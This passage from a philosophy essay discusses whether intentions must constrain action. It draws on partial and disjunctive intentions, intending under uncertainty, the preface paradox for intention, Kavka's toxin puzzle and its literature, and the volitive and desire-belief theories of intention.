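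The new norm, End-Intention Consistency, is quite permissive. Suppose dividing her attention cut the player's chance to 5% at each target, so that she had a 10% chance of the reward instead of 40%. Shooting at both would be silly, but it would not violate the norm, because neither intention would make the other certain to fail. One can accept this result and say that her mistake would be one of arithmetic, not a conflict between her intentions. But it means two plans can interfere badly with each other without violating the norm. Bratman's demand applies earlier, as soon as she believes she cannot achieve both.

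### Overdue library books

In 2008 Richard Holton proposed a compromise for cases of this kind, in which the agent intends both things but only partially. His main example is someone whose library books are so overdue that he will lose his borrowing privileges unless he returns or renews them today. He could drop them off while cycling home from a seminar, but his head will be full of ideas and he may well ride straight past the library. He could renew them online at home, but for that he needs the laptop he usually leaves at work. So he takes both the books and the laptop to the seminar.

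Holton calls an intention partial if the agent has at least one other intention designed to achieve the same end. He models this on partial belief. A person can consistently give rain a 45% chance and a dry day a 55% chance, even though only one of them can happen. Holton thinks partial intentions can likewise aim at incompatible things. They otherwise work much like ordinary intentions. The borrower, for example, has stopped looking for further ways to save his privileges and can plan the rest of his evening around the two he has.

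Archer argues in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?* that we can describe the borrower without them. A good description has to explain why it is rational for him to have both plans and why, as long as he has both, it would be irrational to leave either the books or the laptop behind. Two full intentions would explain the heavy bag but make him inconsistent. A single intention to return or renew the books would be consistent, but then he could leave the laptop at work, because returning the books would be enough.

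Perhaps the borrower fully intends to return the books, and intends to renew them if he fails to return them. Archer rejects this too, arguing that "renew if I do not return" is logically equivalent to "return or renew". That argument seems inadequate because it treats a conditional intention as an intention to make a logical formula true. A conditional intention can require preparation before the agent knows whether she will act on it, as when the councillor had to collect signatures before she knew whether she would run. Likewise, a borrower who intends to renew the books if he forgets to return them has to take his laptop. Ginet, in a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, describes the borrower in roughly this way and cites his preparations as evidence that he has conditional plans.

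A back-up plan cannot explain the video game, though, because the player doesn't wait for one attempt to fail before making the other. Ginet gives an example of simultaneous attempts in which someone faces double doors that open in only one direction, and pushes one door while pulling the other. This person intends to do both, and to open the doors by one of these actions. The intention is not partial, and the person can carry out all of it.

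Archer's main complaint is that Holton's definition describes the situation that partial intentions were supposed to explain. The question was how the borrower can rationally pursue two incompatible plans, and defining a partial intention as the kind people have when they pursue more than one plan for the same end does not answer it. The parallel with belief is also limited, because someone can be unsure of getting a promotion by the end of the year without having a separate attitude towards not getting it, whereas Holton's partial intentions always come at least in pairs.

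On Archer's account, the borrower fully intends to keep his library privileges, and he intends to try to do so both by returning the books and by renewing them. He cannot do both, but he can try to do both. Holton had already objected that it is odd to speak of trying when the library is not under siege. He adds that if the man gets home and finds the books still in his bag, he has not even tried to return them. Archer replies that forgetfulness is as real an obstacle as a siege, and that a person can intend to try and then forget to.

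But Archer thinks that an intention to try to return the books does require the borrower to pack them. He gives the example of Emma, who is bidding on a vase at an auction. Although she has $500, she stops bidding when the price passes $350, and at that moment she is no longer trying to buy the vase. In this sense, trying to do something involves doing whatever seems necessary for it and is in one's power. A borrower who decides to leave the books at work is therefore no longer trying to return them. This sense of "trying" also fits the video game, because the player does not believe she has to ignore target 2 to hit target 1, even though ignoring it would improve her odds.

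In a footnote, Archer suspects that the demand for means and the demand for consistency apply to exactly the same attitudes. If so, no intention could require means while allowing a rival, and Holton's partial intentions would be impossible. Archer does not develop the argument. The borrower looks like a counterexample, since he has to pack the books even though his plan to return them allows for his rival plan to renew them. Archer can answer that the pressure to pack comes from the intention to try to return the books, which is consistent with the intention to try to renew them. His suspicion therefore depends on his account of trying.

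### One plan with two branches

Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, also does without partial intentions, but he puts both options inside a single full intention. His example is a person who has decided to spend part of the summer either at a conference in Italy or at a festival in Austria held at the same time. She cannot yet tell which would be better but expects to know more later.

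The holidaymaker has reason to keep both trips possible for now, even if this means two sets of bookings. She differs from someone who reaches for a tray of two cookies and does not mind which he gets, since he only has to end up with a cookie and can take the other if one disappears. According to Ferrero, she intends to pursue both trips until she works out which is better or can no longer pursue both. She then intends to continue with only the better one if she has worked out which it is, and otherwise to pick one as though she were indifferent. She knows throughout that she cannot take both trips.

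An intention with this content passes both of Archer's tests. The borrower is consistent, because he never plans to both return and renew the same books. He also has to pack the laptop, because he intends to keep both options open and needs it to do so.

Ferrero argues that all the usual demands on intentions apply fully to such an intention. It requires the holidaymaker to pursue the means to both trips. It is as stable as any other intention, because dropping Austria when Italy turns out to be better is the next stage of the plan, not a change of mind. Other people can rely on it too. Until she chooses, the holidaymaker may even be easier to predict than someone who simply intends to go to Italy, because she will avoid any step towards Italy that would rule out Austria.

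Ferrero and Holton disagree about what explains the agent's actions. In another of Holton's examples, a storm has brought down a tree, and the homeowner might lever it away, saw it up, drag it off with a rope or phone a tree company. Holton says that only a partial intention to use the company explains why he phones them. Ferrero replies that the larger plan explains the call just as well, because the man is keeping that option open. The plan also explains why he phones now, since he will be busy preparing the other options later. A partial intention to use the company does not involve the saw or the rope, so it cannot explain the timing.

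The account needs a small change to fit the video game, because the player never works out which target is better and goes after both until she hits one. With that change, it describes her well, since her plan as a whole rules out many things, such as answering the phone with one hand, even though its two branches do not rule each other out. Of the proposals so far, this one requires the least change to the planning theory, because it keeps the consistency demand and adds no new kind of state.

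A supporter of Holton could still ask how pursuing Italy "for now" differs from partially intending to go there. The two sides expect the same behaviour from the holidaymaker, but they disagree about whether consistency applies to each branch of her plan or only to the plan as a whole. If it applies to each branch, the branches need a special exemption.

### "I will probably go to the store today"

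The player and the borrower each have a second way of getting what they want. *Uncertainty and Intention* (Lennertz, 2023) considers someone with only one plan who is unsure of carrying it out. On a busy Friday, a woman's roommate tells her they have run out of eggs, and she answers, "I will probably go to the store today." On a free Sunday, she would have left out "probably".

Her answer raises a problem for two principles about intention. The first is that a person who intends to do something believes she will do it. Philosophers who accept this can point out that it sounds odd to say "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go." The second is that a person who intends to do something is committed to doing it. Lennertz argues that at least one of these principles must be false.

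The woman's words directly express high confidence that she will go, but she also seems to be telling her roommate something about her plans. Lennertz narrows this to an ordinary intention or a partial one by ruling out three alternatives. First, she is doing more than predicting that she will go, which is all a habitual sleepwalker would be doing if he used the same words about his afternoon nap. Second, she is not predicting what she will intend later, as someone might who thinks the trip is a bad idea now but expects to crave snacks after a few drinks. Third, she could have a conditional intention, such as to go if the store is open late, but her roommate understands her without knowing of any such condition, so this is not what she has told him.

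Suppose she cannot get to the store without her car, and after answering she lends it to a neighbour for the whole day. Lennertz imagines the roommate saying, "Dude, what the hell?" Unless the woman has given up the trip, she seems to have violated the norm of taking the necessary means to one's ends, just as she would have if she had never said "probably". By contrast, a sleepwalker who bolts the front door before his nap only has to revise his forecast.

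If she has an ordinary intention, intending to do something does not imply believing that one will do it. By saying "probably", she suggests that she does not outright believe she will go, just as saying that most of the guests came suggests that some did not. She does not seem irrational either, so Lennertz thinks the principle that intending implies believing fails even when limited to rational people. Bratman had reached a similar view by considering his own bike ride home. He might plan to stop at a bookstore while knowing that he tends to go on "automatic pilot" once he is riding. He would believe neither that he will stop nor that he won't, but he would still plan to stop.

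If instead she has a partial intention, the principle about commitment fails. At least in some cases, she can reconsider the trip during the day, or not go when the time comes, without violating any norm. So she has an intention of a kind, but it does not commit her to going.

Lennertz does not choose between these diagnoses. In favour of partial intentions, he notes that a person can say "I may go to the store today, but I may not" without expressing contradictory plans. The roommate would also have more reason to complain about a missed trip if the speaker had left out "probably". But that might be because he would have relied on something false she told him, rather than because her intention would have been stronger.

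However, partial intentions are not much like degrees of confidence. If someone said she probably wouldn't go to get eggs, and then went, nobody would say that she had carried out a weak intention. Holton's definition does not fit her either, because she need not have any other plan for getting eggs. Lennertz also doubts that ordinary commitment comes in degrees, since it makes little sense to be partially committed to picking up the children from practice.

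He credits an anonymous reviewer with a distinction that may matter more than the choice of diagnosis. The woman may say "probably" because she does not know whether the store will be open when she is free, in which case she can still be completely settled on going. Or she may say it because she has left herself room to change her mind, in which case she is less settled. Only the second kind of uncertainty makes her intention constrain her less, and we cannot tell from her remark about the eggs which kind she has.

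### Planning to do what one believes one will not do

The woman with the car merely lacks the belief that she will succeed, but in separate work Núñez describes people who outright believe they will fail. One is a fisherman who hears on the radio that a storm is coming. He will survive only if he reaches the shore before it hits, and he believes from long experience that he will not. But he is not certain, so he heads for the shore.

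He has settled on getting back and does not keep reopening the question. He gives up on catching more fish and starts the motor at once. The planning theory expects an intention to have these effects. Someone might object that he intends only to try to get back. Núñez answers that everyone agrees it is rational for him to think and act exactly as he would if he intended to get back. If intending something consists in being disposed to think and act in those ways, then he intends to get back, and his intention is rational.

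The example depends on the difference between believing something and being certain of it. A man who believes that his blood group is O-positive can reasonably say so in a student's survey. If a paramedic is about to give him a transfusion, he should pay $10 for a test. He believes the same thing in both cases, but relying on it is too risky in the second. When the stakes are high enough, sensible people plan by probabilities instead of by what they believe outright. They will then violate requirements that compare their intentions with their beliefs, but it is unfair to fault them for this.

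The requirement about means has the same problem. A zoo vet intends to save a newborn gorilla and believes that it will die unless it gets an organ from its sibling. The transplant would severely harm the sibling, so she chooses an experimental treatment with a slight chance of working. She has not adopted the means she believes necessary, but she has a good reason to act on the chance that her belief is wrong.

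Núñez suggests comparing an agent's intentions with the assumptions she relies on when deliberating. When the fisherman decides what to do, he does not assume that he will fail, so his intention does not clash with his assumptions. If he were certain of failing, it might still be irrational for him to intend to get back, and Núñez leaves room for a requirement against such an intention.

This repair does not help the video game player. She knows that she cannot hit both targets, and she takes this for granted when she chooses her strategy. If she intends to hit both, she still violates the repaired requirement. To defend her, one must also claim that two intentions conflict only when having one would prevent the other from succeeding.

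### A diary with a hundred entries

Small doubts about carrying out each of many plans can add up to a large doubt about carrying out all of them. Suppose a woman has a hundred appointments over the next three months. She intends to keep every one, and she has a 98% chance of keeping each. If the risks are independent, her chance of keeping all hundred is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so she reasonably believes that she will miss at least one.

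This is a version of the puzzle in Goldstein's *A Preface Paradox for Intention* (2016), which adapts a paradox about belief. In the original, an author believes each statement in her book but admits in the preface that the book must contain some mistakes. One norm Goldstein considers, Agglomeration, requires a person who intends one thing and intends another to intend the two together. Applied repeatedly, it would require the woman to intend to keep all hundred appointments, although she believes that she will not keep them all.

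She also breaks Bratman's consistency demand, because she cannot carry out everything she plans if her belief about the missed appointment is true. She could restore consistency by cancelling appointments, but no sensible person would cancel sixty-six of them for the sake of coherence, which is what she would have to do to have just over an even chance of keeping the remaining thirty-four.

Goldstein concludes that Agglomeration is false and that intentions come in degrees, and that these degrees follow the rules of probability. Someone can then strongly intend to keep each appointment but only weakly intend to keep them all, just as each can have a 98% chance of being kept while the whole set has a 13% chance. On his view, someone intends something to the degree that they have the dispositions that go with fully intending it.

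That works best for someone whose dispositions are a little weak, such as a woman who sometimes cannot face the dentist. Suppose instead that she is fully disposed to turn up every time, and her only doubts are about trains and illness. She then has each intention to the full degree. Things that each have a probability of 1 also have a probability of 1 together, so she should fully intend to keep all hundred appointments, which brings the paradox back. Núñez's approach suits her better. She does not plan her months on the assumption that she will miss an appointment, since she has no idea which one it would be. She can therefore intend to keep them all while believing that she will miss at least one, much as the fisherman intends to reach the shore.

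### Which constraint gives way

In all of these cases, the intention still controls conduct. The player's hand follows target 1, the fisherman starts his motor, and the woman with the diary is ready to leave for each appointment. The woman who needs eggs comes closest to being an exception, if "probably" means that she may change her mind, but until she does, she still tends towards going.

An intention can meet one part of deliberative constraint, the call for means, without meeting the other, the exclusion of rivals. All of these intentions still call for means, which is why it would be a mistake to lend out the car or leave the laptop at work. The player's aim at target 1 and the borrower's plan to return his books do not exclude rivals. The woman with the diary loses less of the constraint, because she still refuses a second appointment at an hour that is already taken. The fisherman's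 intention excludes rivals as strictly as any other intention does.

The rational requirement still applies, but in a different form. For the fisherman, it no longer depends on what he believes outright. A player who intends to hit both targets violates it only if the second intention would defeat the first.

So at most, these cases could show that an intention can require an agent to take means to its end while letting her pursue a rival plan as long as both might still succeed. Even that depends on counting each branch of a divided plan as an intention. If Ferrero is right that the player has one intention with two branches, that intention excludes its rivals like any other, and her case is not an example of a non-constraining intention.

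## Can an agent intend an act only for the reward of intending it?

The fisherman wants to reach the shore, and the borrower wants to keep his library privileges. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described someone who, by contrast, has no wish to do an act and would profit only from intending it. An eccentric billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but would not endanger your life or do lasting harm. If you intend at midnight tonight to drink it tomorrow afternoon, he will pay you a million dollars in the morning. A brain scanner will establish whether you had the intention. You do not have to drink the toxin to get the money, which would reach your account hours before the time for drinking, and you are then free to change your mind.

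Kavka rules out the obvious tricks. You may not create an outside incentive to drink, such as a contract that gives your dearest possessions to your worst enemy if you don't. You also may not hire a hypnotist to plant the intention, or arrange to forget the main facts. You have to form the intention in the ordinary way, by deciding. According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational person could not do this. That is odd, because drinking from a vial is easy and a million dollars is an excellent reason to form a simple intention.

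Suppose, to put an invented figure on the illness, that you would pay $10,000 to avoid it. The offer then has four possible results:

| | Drink the toxin | Do not drink it |
|---|---|---|
| **Intend at midnight** | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Do not intend** | −$10,000 | $0 |

You are $1 million better off if you had the intention to drink the toxin, and $10,000 better off if you don't drink it. These gains are independent, so the best result is to intend to drink and then not drink.

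If people could adopt an intention at will, and it had no bearing on what they did next, anyone could win the million dollars without drinking the toxin. They could form the intention to drink it a minute before midnight and pour it down the sink after breakfast. The offer would be no more puzzling than an offer of a million dollars for picturing a glass of water.

But the ordinary kind of constraint also allows the best result. The traveller who stayed on until Tuesday had an intention to fly that constrained her until her friend fell ill. Similarly, you could have an intention at midnight that disposed you to drink, and drop it at nine when the money arrived. Kavka's terms allow this. So the difficulty must already exist at midnight, when you can foresee what you will do once you have been paid, and cannot be that the intention would force you to drink in the afternoon.

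### Reasons to intend and reasons to drink

Kavka argued that you cannot intend to drink the toxin because you know at midnight that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. He took intentions to be "dispositions to act that are based on reasons to act". The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink, but it cannot support that intention if intentions must be based on reasons for the act.

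Heuer (2018), in *Reasons to Intend*, compares intending for a reward with believing for one. Suppose you would have a better chance of getting an attractive job if you believed that a certain politician was a good president. You may have a reason to want the belief, but you cannot simply form it, because beliefs respond to evidence. Heuer calls evidence a standard reason for believing and the job a non-standard one. The standard reasons for an intention are reasons to do the intended act, and the billionaire's money is a non-standard reason.

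People can probably form intentions by considering more than the reasons for the act. The traveller might be unable to choose between the cab and the bus, and on Friday night settle on the cab just so that she can stop thinking about it and get some work done. The benefit comes from having decided, and she would get it even if she never took the cab. Someone might also choose the plan she expects to stick to, because she dislikes changing her mind. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* takes cases of both kinds from the philosophers Randolph Clarke and Thomas Pink and uses them to argue that benefits of intending can properly influence a decision.

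In these cases, however, the agent also has some reason to do what she decides on. Taking a cab, for example, will get her to the airport. This suggests a milder principle, that the benefits of intending an act can lead you to intend it unless you believe you will have no reason to do it. The toxin case fails this test because you believe you will have no reason to drink the toxin. Kavka and several later writers accepted the milder principle, and it explains why most of us would fail to win the prize.

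### A man who could win

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, tries to construct an agent who violates the milder principle and still gets paid. He makes the task harder by supposing that the billionaire pays only an agent who is convinced at midnight that she will have no reason to drink.

His warm-up case is Fred, who slips the toxin into the tea he always has in the afternoon and arranges to forget doing so. At midnight, Fred intends to drink the toxin the next day without realising it. He knows he has a reason to drink tea but none to drink toxin. He does not win, because forgetting is against the rules. He would also be drinking the toxin unintentionally, so the case leaves open whether an intention to do something *intentionally* has to rest on a reason for doing it.

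The case of Fred's brother Ted fills that gap. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-fatal liquid toxin that comes near him, whether because Ted mistakes it for iced tea or because he is sleepwalking. The genius cares only that Ted drinks it, and does not interfere if he knows Ted will drink it on purpose. Ted keeps every intention until he carries it out or deliberately abandons it, and he would not abandon one without a reason.

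When the billionaire turns up, Ted sees that he is going to drink the toxin anyway. He can choose only whether to drink it intentionally, and he does not mind either way. He uses the million dollars to make the choice, just as people sometimes toss a coin to choose between two equally good options, even though the coin gives them no reason to prefer either. He decides to drink the toxin in his kitchen at 12:01, stirred into a milk shake to improve the taste. He will have no reason to drop the intention in the morning, because dropping it would not spare him the illness. He therefore expects it to last and to lead him to drink on purpose.

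The genius only removes Ted's reason for changing his mind. This may seem like another forbidden trick, but a contract with an enemy would break the rules by giving you a reason to drink, and the genius gives Ted no such reason.

Mele thinks Ted is rational to form the intention to drink the toxin at midnight. By the afternoon, he has the money and no longer has a reason for the intention, but he has no reason to give it up either. Mele compares him with Sam, who would win a million dollars by swimming the English Channel but knows he cannot swim. Perhaps Sam has a reason to swim the Channel, but it would be pointless for him to intend to. It would be just as pointless for Ted to intend to leave the toxin alone. Mele describes Ted as stuck with an intention that is no longer rational but not irrational either.

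Like everyone else, Ted has no reason to drink the toxin. This does not stop him from intending to drink it, so it cannot by itself be what stops other people. Unlike Ted, most people are convinced that they will not drink it. Mele concludes that, leaving aside unconscious intentions, a person cannot intend to do something while convinced that she will not even try to do it. On this account, having no reason to drink stops ordinary people from intending to drink only because it convinces them that they will not try.

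Ted's life is absurd, but that does not weaken the argument much. Kavka made a claim about all intentions, so one possible exception is enough to refute it. However, his case cannot show how often reasons and intentions diverge in ordinary life.

### Belief or motive?

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* accepts that Ted can win but explains this differently. It distinguishes normative reasons from motivating ones. A normative reason shows that an act is desirable or required by some standard, such as prudence or morality. A motivating reason is the state of mind that moved the agent, and it can explain what she did even if she had no normative reason to do it. People sometimes want things because those things are bad, and weak-willed people form intentions they think are unjustified.

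The paper proposes that you cannot intend to do something later if you believe that you will then have no motivating reason that could explain your doing it intentionally. An ordinary person foresees no such motive for drinking the toxin. Ted has no normative reason to drink, but he can foresee that he will still have his intention and will have no reason to revoke it, because he is going to drink regardless. The paper counts this as a motive. That motive explains why Ted does not believe that he will fail to try, so the belief that Mele relies on is a by-product.

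Mele would probably not accept that Ted's intention supplies a reason. If someone asks Ted why he turned on his computer, he can answer "Because I intended to". That answer shows that he didn't do it by accident, but his reason was that he wanted to show his daughter how the computer worked. One possible reply is that the paper counts a wider range of mental states as motives than the usual pairing of a desire with a belief. But if a surviving intention can be a motive, an ordinary person who intended to drink would have one too, provided that her intention survived. She cannot count on that because she expects to change her mind in the morning. This makes the paper's explanation look much like Mele's.

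The two proposals give different results for some people. Consider a man who badly wants to make peace with his brother but is convinced, after years of putting it off, that he will never pick up the phone. He expects to have a motive for ringing, so the paper's principle allows him to intend to ring, but Mele's does not. If Mele is right about this man, the belief that one will not try can rule out an intention even when no motive is missing, and it is hard to see how it could be merely a by-product. If Mele is wrong, someone can intend an act while fully expecting the intention to have no effect. My own sense of the word "intend" favours Mele, since the man sounds more like someone who wishes he would ring. But he is not very different from the person who lies in bed intending to get up, and many philosophers are willing to say that she has the intention.

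### Taking the money and drinking the toxin

Unlike nearly everyone else, the philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think that a rational person can form the intention, collect the money and then drink.

Gauthier assumes that you cannot form the intention and then not drink. This removes the $1,000,000 cell from the table and leaves $990,000 as the best result. Drinking the toxin is part of the course of action that leads to that result, and Gauthier thinks this gives you a reason to drink it in the afternoon. You can then form the intention without deceiving yourself, because you expect to have a reason to carry it out.

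McClennen relies on what he calls resolute choice. A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start, adopts the best one she can carry out, and sticks to it even if she would otherwise later prefer to do something else. Someone who does whatever is best from each moment onwards would not drink the toxin in the afternoon. Because he can predict this at midnight, he cannot form the intention and gets nothing. The resolute agent drinks the toxin, has a miserable day, and ends up $990,000 ahead.

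The idea is more appealing when two people are involved. Suppose your neighbour will help with your harvest this week only if she can tell that you intend to help with hers next week. Once your crop is in, you may have nothing further to gain from helping her. If rational people always drop their intentions at that point, and you both know it, neither of you will help the other. Gauthier used a case like this to argue that an agent can rationally form an intention for the benefits of having it.

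Heuer objects that a rational agent knows she does not need to drink in order to get the money. If intending to drink would rationally commit her to drinking, this knowledge should prevent her from forming the intention. The objection also has force against Gauthier. When the afternoon comes, she could easily pour the vial down the sink, so not drinking is feasible in the ordinary sense. Gauthier must mean that a *rational* agent could not abandon the plan, but that is what he needs to establish. The same applies to the harvest case, although many people would say that you owe your neighbour something there, while no one is obliged to the billionaire to drink.

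Bratman allows people to take the benefits of intending into account, but only if they expect it to be rational to carry out the intention. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that he adds a no-regret condition, under which the agent must not later regret having stuck to her plan. Someone who plans to have one glass of wine at dinner and resists a second is usually glad the next morning that she did. But if she drinks the toxin, she spends the evening in pain, knowing that she had the money before she drank. She may be delighted with the day as a whole, but drinking added nothing to it. Heuer groups Bratman with McClennen as a defender of resolution, but the no-regret condition seems to commit Bratman to disagreeing with McClennen about whether drinking the toxin is rational.

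Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, also criticises Gauthier and McClennen, focusing on the connection each makes between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it. Whether or not their view is correct, the intentions it describes constrain the agent. A resolute agent's intention constrains her more than most intentions do, since she carries it out after she has received the benefit that led her to form it.

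### Intending as a move in a decision tree

Decision theory normally cannot represent the billionaire's offer, because it assumes that payoffs depend on what the agent does, and the billionaire pays for what she intends. The theory represents a problem as a tree of choices and chance events in which every path ends in a payoff. An intention can appear in the tree only as a plan, which lists what the agent will do at each choice she reaches, and she should follow the plan with the highest expected value. Van Hees and Roy (2007) point out in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* that such plans are not quite redundant even for an ideal agent with unlimited powers of calculation, because she can use them to break ties between equally good options.

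Van Hees and Roy make two changes. The first covers cases in which people do the same thing with different intentions and get different results. In an example they borrow from Bratman, one wartime pilot bombs a school to kill the children and terrorise the population. Another bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door. The children die either way, but the first pilot may be more likely to face prosecution for war crimes. To tell the pilots apart, the theorist adds a branch to the tree in which the school is empty. Only the second pilot would drop his bombs there, so the two have different plans even though they act alike when the children are present. The payoff can then depend on the plan as well as on the path through the tree.

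This still does not capture the toxin case, because the billionaire pays for forming an intention, and the tree does not yet contain that event. The second change makes forming an intention a separate move. The agent first chooses whether to intend to drink and, if she forms the intention, later chooses whether to drink. Van Hees and Roy assume that nobody offers the toxin to an agent who has not formed the intention, so their tree has three endings instead of the four in the table.

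They then impose two rules on the agent. The payoff rule requires her plan to have the highest expected value, and the consistency rule requires a plan that includes forming an intention to do something to include doing it as well. With the figures used here, no plan satisfies both rules. Intending and not drinking is worth the most, $1,000,000, but it breaks the consistency rule. Intending and drinking is consistent but worth only $990,000, and not intending is consistent but worth nothing, so both break the payoff rule.

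The conflict also arises outside the toxin case. Van Hees and Roy prove that whenever an agent can choose to form an intention and later choose to do something else, some set of payoffs makes their rules incompatible. One such set rewards her only for forming the intention and then not acting on it.

The main positions on the puzzle result from applying the rules in different ways. If the agent applies the consistency rule first and then picks the most valuable remaining plan, she drinks the toxin and keeps $990,000, as Gauthier recommends. If she starts from the afternoon's choice, she sees that she will choose not to drink. The consistency rule then prevents her from forming the intention at midnight, and she ends up with nothing, as Kavka expected. Without the consistency rule, she can intend to drink, then not drink, and get the full million.

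The last possibility is an intention that does not constrain what the agent does, which the model excludes by assumption. Van Hees and Roy take the consistency rule from the planning theory's claim that intentions control conduct. Their tree shows what follows if intentions constrain in this way, but it cannot be evidence that they do. The model also does not cover an agent who sincerely forms the intention and then unexpectedly changes her mind, because their ideal agents know everything relevant in advance.

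### What people say about a professed intention

Philosophers usually support their verdict on the toxin by imagining the offer and finding that they could not take it up. In *Toxic intentions*, Buckwalter and Turri (2024) instead used three experiments to test whether the ordinary concept of intention includes a reasons constraint, meaning that nobody can voluntarily intend to do something she has no practical reason to do. The rival view, which they call pure voluntarism, is that people have the same voluntary control over their intentions as over their decisions.

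The results favoured voluntarism. As Buckwalter, Rose and Turri summarise them in *Impossible Intentions*, participants attributed an intention to a character based on his saying that he had chosen to intend. They denied that he had good reason to do something such as drink a toxic chemical, but still judged that he voluntarily intended to do it. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that the ordinary concept of intention does not support a reasons constraint.

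However, a participant who agrees that a man intends to drink may only be taking him at his word. *Impossible Intentions* tested this worry in a separate set of three experiments on whether people can intend what they believe to be impossible. In the first, 540 adults in the United States read about characters such as a captured soldier who says that withstanding torture is impossible but that he will do it. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, their average agreement that the character intended the act was 5.25 when the character thought it impossible and 6.32 when the character thought it possible.

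The second experiment, with 290 participants, concerned Sabrina, a physicist who says that a proof is impossible but that she will solve it. When participants could answer only that she did or did not intend to solve it, 94% said that she did. When they could answer either that she "actually does intend" to solve it or that she "is only telling herself she intends" to, only 46% chose the first answer, which is no better than chance. Among participants who read that Sabrina thought the proof possible, 92% still said that she actually intended to solve it. So many people in the first group seem to have said that she intended to solve it because they could not answer that she was deceiving herself.

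For the third experiment, Buckwalter and colleagues added a sentence to the story saying that Sabrina cancels all her other work and puts all her time, attention and resources into the proof. Participants again chose between saying that she really intended to solve it and saying that she only told herself so. Of the 60 people who read the impossible version, 82% now said that she really intended to solve it, whereas people had been divided when she only announced her intention. Buckwalter and colleagues treat the new sentence as stronger evidence of her intention, but it also describes a constraint, since her plan now excludes rival projects and determines what she does all day.

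Participants might still attribute an intention to someone whose life went on as before, since the evidence may only have convinced them that Sabrina was sincere. But this finding means the toxin results give weaker support for an intention without constraint, because participants who attribute an intention to a man may be assuming it will affect him in the usual ways.

Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues report six experiments that also count against a simple voluntarism. They found that people think of reasoning as a partly independent process, and think that others can form new rational states of mind by using it but not by overriding it. This view predicted participants' judgments about which beliefs, desires and intentions other people could form. The two sets of results are compatible if people think that the toxin drinker can form the intention but would be irrational to do so.

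A survey of this kind can show what people mean by "intend", which matters when a philosopher claims that the meaning of the word rules something out. But it cannot show that anyone who accepted the offer would be in the right state at midnight, and the billionaire pays according to the scanner, whatever onlookers would say. Buckwalter and colleagues make a similar concession about their results, since an intention can be conceptually possible even if people are not commonly able to form it.

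### Could an idle intention win the money?

Suppose that at midnight you could put yourself into a state with the content "I will drink the toxin tomorrow" that had no tendency to make you drink. Nor would it lead you to cancel tomorrow's dinner, although anyone who expected to drink would know she would be too ill to eat. Kavka does not say what the scanner detects, so we cannot tell from his description alone whether you would be paid. Most philosophers assume you would not be. If they assume this because the state does not constrain what you do, they cannot then use the puzzle to prove that intentions must constrain.

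The puzzle still provides some evidence. If idle intentions were real and easy to form, we would expect people to find the offer easy. Instead, they report that they could say the words to themselves but could not settle on drinking. This could be because there are no idle intentions, or because there are some but nobody can form them by deciding to.

Suppose you know that neither your state nor anything else will ever lead you to drink. You will then be convinced that you won't even try, so according to Mele's principle, you do not intend to drink. If Mele is right, nobody can knowingly have an idle intention to do something that she has no other motive to do.

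Ted is no exception. He wins because he expects his intention to work like his others and lead him to drink on purpose. If he knew his intentions had no influence on what he did, he would expect the genius to trick him into drinking as usual and would have no grounds for thinking he would try to drink.

But Mele's principle does not apply to someone who is mistaken about her own state. The traveller who felt no tendency to leave at six had assumed all weekend that she would go. She never believed that she would not try, so the principle gives no reason to deny that she intended to fly.

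We also can't learn much from the puzzle about intentions that people acquire without deciding. Kavka had to forbid hypnotists because a hypnotist might succeed in giving you the intention. You could then wake up with the money, feel inclined to drink the toxin, change your mind and throw it away. The intention would have constrained you for a few hours, even though you never had a reason to drink. A hypnotist might instead plant a state that never inclined you to drink, and we would have to decide whether that state should count as an intention before we could build the scanner.

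## Which theories of intention leave room for intentions that do not constrain?

The hypnotist's subject wakes with a mental state whose content is "I will drink the toxin", but she has no inclination to drink it. Whether she intends to drink it depends on what makes a state an intention, and the planning theory is only one account of that. Several other theories require less of an intention in some respect, though most of them require at least as much in another.

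### What the agent prefers and what she brings about

Older philosophers of the will were mostly interested in what an intention expresses. Lumer (2011), in *The Volitive and the Executive Function of Intentions*, calls this its volitive function. An intention has this function if it represents the act the person prefers on the whole, after combining her wants, feelings and beliefs about the options. Its executive function is to represent an act and tend to cause it, which is roughly conduct control. If a theory required only the volitive function, it would be easy to have idle intentions. The traveller would intend to fly as long as she preferred flying, even if the preference had no tendency to make her act.

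Lumer rejects that theory and requires both functions. He argues that without the executive function, intentions would be "powerless desires" and people would be spectators of their own lives. If the volitive function were missing, something other than the person would control her behaviour. His argument is practical, since he wants the concept of intention to capture what is valuable about acting, and he says that his method goes beyond describing what people ordinarily mean by the word. The argument therefore gives a good reason to want intentions that control conduct, but a weaker reason to deny that other kinds of intention exist.

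Lumer is more permissive about breakdowns. In locked-in syndrome, a patient's brain loses nearly all contact with the rest of the body, so she may form intentions that have no effect on what she does. Lumer suggests that these still count as intentions because they belong to a kind of state that originally had both functions, or that usually has both in other beings. A preference that never had an executive function does not count, and neither do the executive states of imagined creatures bred to do whatever they are told, with no concerns of their own. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier example of the smoke alarm with a flat battery.

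The example may not fit the rule, though. If the patient's intention still sets off whatever normally happens in the brain at the start of a movement, her paralysis only masks her disposition to act, as the jammed lift did for the traveller. A better example would be an injury that stopped the intention from setting off anything. Lumer's rule would then allow an intention without conduct control. The rule would not cover the hypnotist's subject, because Lumer writes only of states that have lost one of the two functions. Her state neither expresses what she wants nor moves her to act, so on his wording it does not count as an intention and the billionaire does not have to pay.

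The two functions might also belong to separate states. Lumer reads Mele as holding that a judgement that some act is best normally causes a distinct intention, which then controls the movement. Lumer doubts that this distinct state exists, since it would have offered little evolutionary advantage if the judgement could steer the action directly. This argument does not account for ties, such as the one between Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie, where no judgement could steer the action and a separate state of having settled would have a function.

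### Intentions made of desires

On the desire-belief view, an intention is not a further kind of state at all. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, gives three conditions that are together enough for a person to intend an outcome:

- She desires it.
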